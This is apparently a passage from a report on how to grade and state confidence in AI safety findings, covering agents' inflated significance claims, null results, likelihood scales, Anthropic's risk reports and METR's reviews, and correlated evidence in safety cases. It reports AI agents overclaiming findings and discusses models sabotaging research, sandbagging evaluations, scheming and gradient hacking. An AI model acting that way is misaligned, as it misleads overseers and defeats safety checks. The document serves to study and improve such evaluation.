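### When there are no fresh questions

Sometimes an agent has only one dataset and has already examined all of it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested what happens when agents search such data freely. They gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% that the usual standard allows.

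Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had looked at the data before choosing which analyses to run. A result reported as "significant after correction for multiple tests" may therefore still be overstated.

Gunsilius and colleagues' solution takes advantage of the fact that, unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found. They rerun it many times on random parts of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They also run that analysis on each part themselves, to see where its result looks at least as good as the original. They then calculate a multiplier:

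λ = (how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks good) ÷ (how often it chooses the analysis overall)

If the agent ignores the results when choosing, λ is 1. If λ is 2, results that strong appear among the agent's reports twice as often as they should, so the p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no effect) has to be doubled. On data about immigration and support for welfare, one agent had a λ of 2.42 even though it tried to restrain its own search. Correcting for that raises a p-value of 0.03 to 0.07, which is not significant by the usual standard. In simulations, the correction reduced false findings to nearly 5%.

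The method requires fixed instructions, an agent that accurately reports which analysis it ran, and enough money for the reruns. It suits analyses of existing data, where each rerun costs little. If each rerun required training 30 models, writing 400 new questions would be much cheaper.

### Grading null results

Agents' null results need grades as much as their successes do, because an unsupported null result is an overclaim whether or not it counts as reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). In the shadow evaluations, some of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking. The team used a narrower definition, which covered only papers that trick a reviewer into giving a high score to an unsupported, marketable result.

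"The method makes no difference" is a claim about an effect, so the ordinary rules apply. Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025) explain that GRADE raters rate down for imprecision if the interval includes an important effect, but not if the whole interval lies within the range of little or no effect. Suppose a trained model gives 19 deceptive answers to 50 questions and the untrained one gives 20. The rates are almost equal, but the interval for the difference runs from a 17-point increase to a 21-point drop. If the threshold for an important effect is 5 points, the claim is rated down two levels. The agent would need about 740 questions for each model to fit the whole interval within that threshold, even if the two rates were identical.

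The usual standard error formula fails when an experiment finds no misbehaviour, because the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero whether the agent ran ten trials or ten thousand. A grader can instead calculate how high the true rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small.

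| Trials with no misbehaviour | Highest rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Raters should take off at least one level for imprecision if this upper limit is above the rate that a developer can accept.

The effective number of trials is often smaller than the number reported. An agent might run 20 scenarios 50 times each and report 1,000 clean trials. If the scenario largely determines what the model does, the repeats add very little information, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 14% than to 0.3%.

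Souly and colleagues' study shows several other reasons to discount trials. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused the safety research tasks, and a model that openly refuses a task hasn't had much chance to sabotage it in secret. Trials in which the model suspected a test are also doubtful. If 36.3% of 200 trials were like that, as for Sonnet 4.5, the remaining 127 would put the upper limit on the sabotage rate at 2.3% instead of 1.5%. This calculation assumes that models mention their suspicions. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

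The judge can also miss misbehaviour, and if it catches only half, the upper limit doubles. Souly and colleagues' AI judge flagged a few cases as sabotage, and all the ones people reviewed were false alarms. Nobody knows how many real cases it would have missed, because there were no confirmed ones to test it on.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more trials can't rule out a model that sabotages research only when it is sure nobody will catch it, or only after some other trigger. One partial solution is to train a copy of the model to sabotage in this way and run the same test on it. If the test doesn't catch the copy, a clean result for the original is very weak evidence that it doesn't sabotage research.

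## Writing one statement that gives likelihood, certainty and reasons

In the worked experiment, the claim about one benchmark received a moderate grade and the claim about deployed frontier models a very low one. A developer cannot tell from either grade how likely the method is to work. Directive 203, the US intelligence standard, provides terms for likelihood, but an analyst can write "very likely" without following any rule for choosing that term from the evidence. A research agent's write-up needs both Directive 203's likelihood terms and the grading system's rules for assessing evidence.

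### What each system leaves out

| | Directive 203 | GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | How probable a judgement is and, separately, how good its basis is | How well a body of evidence supports a conclusion about one outcome |
| Scale | Seven bands from 1% to 99%, plus undefined confidence levels | High, moderate, low, very low |
| Justification | Sources, assumptions and causes of uncertainty, with no rule for weighing them | A starting level and a reason for every level lost or gained |
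| What is missing | A procedure for rating evidence | The probability that the conclusion is true |

GRADE's omission is easy to overlook because its definition of certainty sounds like a probability. In the worked experiment, the estimated drop in deception, 6 points, exceeds the deployers' threshold of 5, and the evidence loses one level for imprecision. GRADE's standard wording for this result would be that the method "likely has an important benefit". But someone who doubted the method beforehand could reasonably put the chance of a drop above 5 points at only 37%. Readers also can't convert the grades into probabilities using how often graded results hold up, because in Djulbegovic and colleagues' study, results rated very low were as stable as those rated moderate.

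A probability alone is enough for a reader who has to act now and has good reason to trust the number. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, not the reasons for it, because thousands of past forecasts show how reliable the forecaster is, but few research agents have a record like that.

A GRADE rating alone is enough for a team choosing what to replicate, because the reasons for rating a finding down suggest which experiment to run. A developer who could either deploy a model today or test it for another month also needs a probability to judge how risky deployment would be. The rating then helps the developer judge whether a month of testing could change that probability.

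### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, already uses both. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the method in a 2010 guidance note for the panel's authors, who rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement about the finding as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a nine-cell grid, which authors use to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but authors have some discretion over which level to assign to each cell.

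When authors can quantify the uncertainty, they also give a likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The climate panel's bands overlap, unlike those in Directive 203, so an author could truthfully call a 95% chance either "likely" or "very likely". The two systems also define the same words differently. For example, "very likely" starts at 90% for the climate panel and at 80% for intelligence analysts.

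The panel's 2021 report combines likelihood and confidence in its estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It gives a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one, so readers know which end of the range is less secure.

The grid is less demanding than GRADE because it has no starting level and no rule for how much a given flaw should lower confidence. Authors have to provide a traceable account of their reasoning, but this is usually in a long chapter rather than beside the finding. The scales also can't fix a badly stated claim. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the panel's procedures in 2010, criticised authors for assigning high confidence to statements so vague that they were hard to refute.

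Readers have trouble interpreting the likelihood terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities the terms conveyed in sentences from a climate report. The answers differed from the panel's definitions even when the volunteers had those definitions in front of them. Budescu and other colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages in 2014, and people consistently took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the term reduced the error, as it did for Directive 203's terms in Wintle and colleagues' experiment.

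People may also blend the two scales. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause et al., 2022) surveyed experts who had written for the panel. They gave a likelihood term a wider probability range when it came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence", although the guidance gives each term one fixed range. If the panel's own authors blend the scales, readers of an agent's write-up probably will too, so Directive 203's rule of putting the two ratings in separate sentences is worth keeping.

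### A form with six parts

A confidence statement for a research finding could have six parts:

1. the claim and its scope
2. its likelihood, as a number and a word
3. a GRADE certainty rating
4. the reason for each level lost
5. the main alternative explanation
6. the result that would change the judgement

The certainty rating and the reasons come from GRADE, and the likelihood, the alternative explanation and the last part come from Directive 203. Both systems require a clear claim. Nobody has tested this form on readers.

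Combining the systems requires two rules. The agent should choose the word "likely" based only on the probability, not on GRADE's standard wording, or one statement could use it in two senses. The agent should also say, for each reason it rates down the certainty, whether the probability already accounts for that problem. Otherwise a reader who sees "93%" and "moderate certainty" can't tell whether to discount the 93%.

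### Working out the likelihood

In the worked experiment, the trained copy gave deceptive answers 6 percentage points less often than the untrained one on 400 fresh questions, with a standard error of 3.4 points. To get a probability from this, the agent also needs a prior, which describes how plausible each size of effect was before the experiment.

A flat prior is hard to defend for a training method, because it treats a 30-point drop in deception as no less plausible than a 3-point one. A sceptical prior could be a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. Under this prior, the method is as likely to increase deception as to reduce it, and there is about a two-thirds chance that the effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction.

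The agent then takes a weighted average of the prior and the result. The weight on the result is

w = 5² ÷ (5² + 3.4²) = 0.68

The estimated drop shrinks from 6 points to 0.68 × 6 = 4.1, and its standard deviation is √0.68 × 3.4 = 2.8. Zero is therefore about 1.46 standard deviations below the estimate, and 93% of a bell curve lies above that point. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table, with the terms from Directive 203:

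| Claim | Flat prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| The method reduces deception at all | 96%, almost certain | 93%, very likely |
| It reduces deception by more than 5 points | 62%, likely | 37%, unlikely |
| It reduces deception by more than 10 points | 12%, very unlikely | 2%, almost no chance |

One set of answers thus supports six of the directive's seven terms, depending on the prior and the threshold. The terms can also mislead readers about how much the choice of prior matters. Moving from 96% to 93% changes the term but would hardly ever change a decision. A move from 62% to 37% might well change a decision, yet the climate panel's scale calls both figures "about as likely as not". Readers can see this if they are given the numbers.

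An agent should fix its prior and threshold before seeing the result, because choosing the prior afterwards would let it choose the likelihood word too. The best guide to the prior is how similar methods have done on fresh questions. If their effects had typically been about 2 points, a prior standard deviation of 2 would be more suitable than 5. The chance of any benefit would then be 81%, and the chance of a drop of more than 5 points would be only 2%. When reasonable priors lead to different decisions, the write-up should give the result for each.

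The calculation accounts only for chance in which questions were included in the test. Suppose a reviewer thought there was a 10% chance that the AI judge was so unreliable that its scores were meaningless. If they were meaningless, the chance of a benefit would return to the prior of 50%, so the overall figure would be 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 89%. In the worked experiment, checks of the judge, the training data and the logs found no problems, so the estimate can stay at 93%.

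### The form filled in

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | On questions like those in this benchmark, the trained copy of this model gives fewer deceptive answers than the untrained copy. The estimated drop is 6 points (95% interval −1 to 13). |
| Likelihood | 93%, very likely (80–95%), with a sceptical prior. For a drop above 5 points: 37%, unlikely (20–45%). |
| Certainty of evidence | Moderate |
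| Reasons for rating down | One level for imprecision, because the interval includes zero. The likelihood already allows for this. |
| Main alternative explanation | The trained model may give shorter or more evasive answers, which leave less room for deception, without being more honest. |
| What would change the judgement | A new test with 1,000 questions for each model. A drop of 8 points would raise the chance of an effect above 5 points from 37% to about 82%. No drop would lower it to about 2%. |

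The last entry follows Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice to tell readers how far new evidence could move a judgement. It shows that the 37% could still change considerably, which neither "unlikely" nor "moderate" conveys.

A typical overclaim from the same experiment would be: "Our method significantly reduces deception in language models, and we are confident that it generalises." The result isn't statistically significant, the agent tested one copy of one model, and "confident" is ambiguous. A corrected version could read:

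> On 400 new questions, training lowered this model's rate of deceptive answers from 40% to 34% (95% interval for the drop: −1 to 13 points). The training very likely reduces deception on such questions (93%), but a drop of more than 5 points is unlikely (37%). The certainty of the evidence is moderate, because the test was too small to rule out that the training had no effect. The model may have become more evasive instead of more honest. We have not tested other models.

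This is longer, but each sentence gives the reader something to use, unlike the dense hedging that David Africa complained about in the shadow evaluations. In an abstract, the agent could keep the first three sentences and leave the rest to the table.

The claim that the method reduces deception in deployed frontier models needs a separate statement. Its certainty is very low, mostly because of indirectness. The agent shouldn't reuse the 93% figure, which doesn't account for that. It could start from how often benchmark gains have held up in production training. If it has no such record, it should say that it has no basis for a figure. Under the climate panel's guidance, authors should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and should explain why they are presenting them. Deception by deployed models would count as a major concern.

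### Anthropic's risk ratings

AI developers have begun to publish confidence statements about much bigger claims. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They were also "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected.

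If "moderately confident" meant a probability of 70%, there would be a 30% chance that the model had such goals or abilities, which sounds too high for a very low overall risk. The two statements can still be consistent, because Bowman and colleagues also analysed each route to sabotage and did not rely on these general points alone. But the reader has to guess whether "moderately" describes a probability or the quality of the evidence.

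Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, extended the approach to four kinds of catastrophic risk:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

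The last rating separates the level of risk from the strength of the grounds, as a good statement should. But readers can't tell from any of the four phrases whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the next edition, the blogger thezvi points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and leans towards "medium" for the misalignment risk that Anthropic called "low". Without definitions, nobody can say how much of that disagreement is about the risk itself rather than the meaning of the words.

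The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) splits its misalignment rating into separate claims, which makes the reasoning easier to inspect. One claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment of this kind is a dangerous fault that affects a model's behaviour across many situations and that nobody has noticed. "Very unlikely" means 5–20% in Directive 203 and 0–10% in the climate panel's scale. Even a 5% chance of such a fault would be alarming, so a number beside the words would matter a great deal.

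In the same edition, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic raised the rating because it had become more uncertain.

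This can be a sound reason for raising a probability. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of an argument that puts the risk at 0.1%, and thinks the risk would be 5% if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, six times the figure in the argument. But if the rating is a single word, a reader who sees it rise can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or the company became less sure. The six-part form would show both the new probability and the reason for the change.

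Anthropic was clearer about an earlier mistake. It found that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. A check of the affected conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", partly because the discovery made it more likely that there were other unknown gaps. Directive 203 requires analysts to tell readers when a judgement has changed, and Anthropic gave the old rating, the new one and the reason.

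### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates each major claim on whether the information is adequate, whether the analysis is rigorous, and whether METR agrees. This lets a reviewer accept a conclusion while criticising the case for it. For example, METR agreed that the sabotage risk was very low but found significant, though non-critical, problems with both the information and the analysis. It thought Anthropic had overestimated how hard it would be for Opus 4 to hide simple misaligned reasoning.

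METR also asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. This is the sixth part of the form. The review also shows the problem with undefined words. The risk of catastrophic sabotage is "low" in its summary and the risk from internal use is "very low" in its conclusions, and a change from one of those ratings to the other made news ten months later.

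When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published that May, found that the section did not adequately support this rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that made the results hard to interpret, and its summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR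 also found that the overall argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it fully.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The rating alone would have told a reader that the two organisations agreed, but not that the published evidence was too weak for the claim, which a certainty grade would have shown.

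By August, the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress, a threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company said this had not happened but was "less confident" in that judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but calls it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic and METR may disagree more than their wording suggests, or not at all. Both could have written these statements even if each put the chance of having crossed the threshold at 30%.

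Sometimes a reviewer knows the reasons but can't publish them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reviewer can reasonably fill in the fourth part of the form this way when the details are secret, though readers still have to trust METR's weighing of the evidence.

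A review's scope affects how much weight its agreement deserves. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. Any outside endorsement that a developer cites as a reason for confidence should include statements like these.

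### Claude's review of the August assessment

The August edition also contains Claude's review of the misalignment section. According to The Next Web, Anthropic let a copy of its model Mythos 5 read internal messages, documents and code, and the model spent 24 minutes checking the draft for distortions, gaps and needless redactions. Claude first declared a conflict of interest, since it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the section candid and largely faithful.

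Claude then made three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. Claude said one part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, and Claude thought the company could have published a less detailed account instead. Anthropic said the first two points would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had more time.

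The conflict of interest was serious because Mythos 5 was one of the two main models whose risk the section assessed. If it had dangerous goals, it would have had a reason to praise a reassuring assessment, so its praise is weak evidence. Its criticisms are more useful because they count against the reassuring conclusion, and anyone with access to Anthropic's records can check them without trusting Claude.

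Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A one-word rating can't show that disagreement. The climate panel would have recorded it on the agreement axis of its grid.

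## Combining many findings into one safety assessment

A safety assessment may draw on dozens of findings, and it can be badly wrong even if every finding is graded accurately. Findings that share a flaw provide less combined evidence than their individual grades suggest. If ten newspapers print the same agency report, they amount to one source, and all ten repeat any mistake the agency made.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, imagine ten papers by a research agent, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming. An assessor who treats the papers as independent will conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the "persona selection model", a theory that explains a model's behaviour by the character it learned to play in training. If the theory is wrong, all ten could mislead in the same direction. The example has no figures, but a short calculation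 with invented ones shows how large the error can be.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a result that appears 90% of the time if the model isn't scheming and 30% of the time if it is. Each result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the model not scheming.

The calculation is easiest with odds. A 20% probability is the same as odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Each independent result divides the odds by 3, so ten results divide them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049:

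0.25 ÷ 59,049 = 0.000004, a probability of about 0.0004%

Now suppose all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false whether or not the model is scheming. If it is false, each result appears 90% of the time either way, so the papers reveal nothing. The probabilities of seeing all ten results are:

- if the model is scheming: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰
- if it isn't: 0.9¹⁰

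Dividing the second by the first gives the combined likelihood ratio:

1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 3¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 10

The odds fall only to 0.025, which is a probability of about 2.4%. That is more than 5,000 times the first answer.

For n papers and a probability q that their shared assumption is false, the ratio is 1 ÷ ((1 − q) ÷ 3ⁿ + q). As n grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and the ratio approaches 1 ÷ q. Doubt about the assumption therefore limits the strength of the combined evidence, however many papers there are. If q is 10%, the ratio stays below 10 even with a thousand papers.

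| Papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

The first row shows why accurate grades for single papers don't prevent the error. The doubtful assumption barely changes the answer for one paper, so a reviewer could reasonably treat it as a minor limitation, but it dominates the total when there are ten papers.

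The papers' agreement doesn't justify trusting the assumption either. In this example, seeing all ten results raises the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to about 12%, because the results rule out almost every case in which the model is scheming and the assumption is true.

### Where the correlations come from

Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of correlation: the agents, the human reviewers' shared biases, and the research process. Agents often share a model and training data, and they may also inherit the same biases from a shared reward model, the system that scores their answers during training. The research process is a source of correlation because studies share methods, concepts and assumptions. For instance, ten honesty tests could all rely on the assumption that the model didn't realise it was in a test.

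Some of these links are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Others don't show up when an assessor compares papers two at a time. Suppose two coins are tossed, and consider three statements: the first coin is heads, the second is heads, and the coins match. Any two of these statements are independent, but knowing whether two are true tells you whether the third is. The findings of several papers can depend on each other in the same way.

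The links between findings can also change suddenly. Many papers might reasonably leave out gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If the next model learns to do it, the conclusions of all those papers fail at once.

### Grouping findings by what they assume

An assessor can start by asking, for each finding, what would have to be false for it to mislead, and then grouping the findings that have the same answer. Each group gets one combined ratio, with the cap applied, and the assessor multiplies only the ratios of different groups. In this table, each assumption has a separate 10% chance of being false:

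| Evidence | Combined ratio | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Ten papers on one assumption | 10 | 2.4% |
| Eleven papers on one assumption | 10 | 2.4% |
| Ten papers on one assumption, one on another | 25 | 1.0% |
| Five papers on each of two assumptions | 93 | 0.3% |

Adding one paper with a different basis more than halves the risk, while an eleventh paper of the same kind does not reduce it. The estimate for two groups of five depends on the groups being separate. If there is a 5% chance of a further flaw that would undermine both, the risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5%.

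Grouping related findings can greatly reduce the number of independent pieces of evidence in a safety assessment. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, partly because the model did badly on eleven tests of situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that nine of the eleven were variations on one task, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish without changing a configuration file. They therefore didn't count the tests as eleven independent pieces of evidence.

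All the tests also assumed that Gemini wasn't deliberately underperforming. A model that did so would do badly on every test, and the reviewers found no proof that Gemini hadn't. They concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviour tested, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the awareness that would matter in deployment.

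### Putting numbers on a safety case

DeepMind's argument was a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Safety engineers have worked for years on how to calculate confidence in a safety case's conclusion. One of the main methods is *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Under this method, assessors first check the argument's logic and look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt it. They assign probabilities only after the argument has passed these checks.

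Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on one claim from a safety case about cyberattacks, that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim holds only if all seven of its components hold. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence in the claim requires 99.3% confidence in each component (the seventh root of 0.95). Barrett, Fox and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, and the seven components were a small part of a much larger case.

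Here, assuming independence makes the total too low. Several components might depend on the same people and budget, and would then tend to hold or fail together. Seven components at 90% each give a total of 48% if they are independent, but 90% if they always hold or fail together. With the ten papers, assuming independence made the total too high, because each paper was supposed to be a separate reason for the same conclusion. Assuming more correlation is therefore not always the cautious choice, and an assessor has to look at how the findings fit together.

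Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidences as a general rule. They offer a choice of formulas, and illustrate them with three supporting claims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the claims relate | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All three must hold, with nothing known about how they depend on each other | At least 55% |
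| All three must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each supports the conclusion, but they all remove the same doubts | 90% |
| Each supports the conclusion independently | 99.7% |

The judgement about dependence moves the answer far more than any plausible argument over whether one claim deserves 80% or 85%.

The calculation should also account for doubt about independence. In another example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubts multiply (5% × 10%) and confidence rises to 99.5%. They then suppose an assessor is only 90% sure that the methods are independent and different enough, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%. That is lower than the confidence from testing alone, which seems too harsh. If dependence could at worst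 make the code analysis redundant, confidence would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

The overall confidence can also depend on how someone divides the work into claims. Where claims cover separate hazards of equal weight, Bloomfield and Rushby average them, so claims at 95% and 50% give 72.5%. Graydon and Holloway, who criticize such methods, point out that replacing the first claim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because each smaller claim would have less evidence and so deserve less confidence. Their reply is fair for a careful engineer, but the problem is more realistic with a research agent that can turn one experiment into ten write-ups with very little effort.

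### Bayesian networks

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing another tool from safety cases, the Bayesian network. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain claim with a table of probabilities, and arrows show which claims depend on which. The ten-paper calculation is a small network in which two nodes, one for scheming and one for the shared assumption, each have arrows to every paper.

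Littlewood and Wright (2007) used such a network in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* to study safety claims that rest on more than one line of argument. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example about software testing. Engineers write both the program and the answer key for its tests from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong in the same way. With figures that Bloomfield and Rushby admit were "plucked from the air", an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time. This falls to 13% if the engineers go ahead only when they are confident that the specification is testable. Even with invented figures, the network shows which check is worth adding.

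The hard part of building the network is identifying which claims to link. A written safety case doesn't record which claims share a hidden dependency, so software can't generate a useful network from it and a person has to find the links. The probability tables also grow quickly. A yes-or-no claim that depends on ten others needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination, unless the assessor uses a simplified rule.

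Even with simplified rules, the work is slow. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that a network for an argument with about 350 nodes would take 14 hours, and would involve as many as 971 decisions if the software supplied no default values. They calculated the hours from assumed times, such as five minutes per piece of evidence, not measured ones. They also modelled the argument as a tree, in which each finding supports only one claim, so the estimate leaves out the search for assumptions that connect the branches.

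An AI model could supply 971 numbers in minutes. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a panel of language models acts as the experts and estimates the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models may well agree because they make the same mistakes.

### Replication by a different model or team

Research on how models fail suggests that having a different company's model repeat the work does less than one might hope to catch errors that agents built on the same model may share.

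*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging n equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r is equivalent to averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and an unlimited number to only 1.3. Three people at 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

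The comparison with people is loose because the human range comes from earlier research. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But models also share mistakes on questions with settled answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

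Choosing better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were both wrong. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent.

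Assessors could instead measure the overlap by giving both models problems with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer a question five times and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. It then divides the number of pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose one model gives a particular wrong answer four times, the other gives it three times, and their remaining answers are correct. Of the 25 pairs, 12 share the wrong answer and 23 contain at least one error, so the overlap is 52%. Nobody seems to have published such figures for alignment experiments, where the errors that matter are in design and interpretation rather than in answers to multiple-choice questions.

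Replication by another model mainly guards against errors that come from the first agent, such as a bug or a misread log. If both agents use the same flawed honesty benchmark, they will agree and both be wrong. When a team tests the same claim by a different method, the result guards against more kinds of error and deserves more weight. Even then, *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes that diverse evidence need not be independent support.

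### Relying on a few decisive studies

An assessor might rely on only a handful of the papers, because fewer findings have fewer links between them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks the handful, the assessor avoids a hard calculation but has to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

In a proposed variation called compactification, an agent periodically writes a few new pieces of research meant to capture what a large collection has taught. A second agent sees only these and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the new pieces score. People could then check this short version properly. But because the score rewards faithfulness to the collection, a short version that repeats a false assumption shared by all the original papers will still score very well.

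A single decisive experiment would avoid the problem, but it would have to meet a high standard. To match the ratio of 93 from two separate groups of five papers, a test that honest models pass 90% of the time would have to catch more than 99% of schemers. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing more than 300 known schemers and catching every one. Researchers would have to create these schemers by training models to scheme, and then assume that they resemble a model that learned to scheme by itself.

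### When nobody knows the correlations

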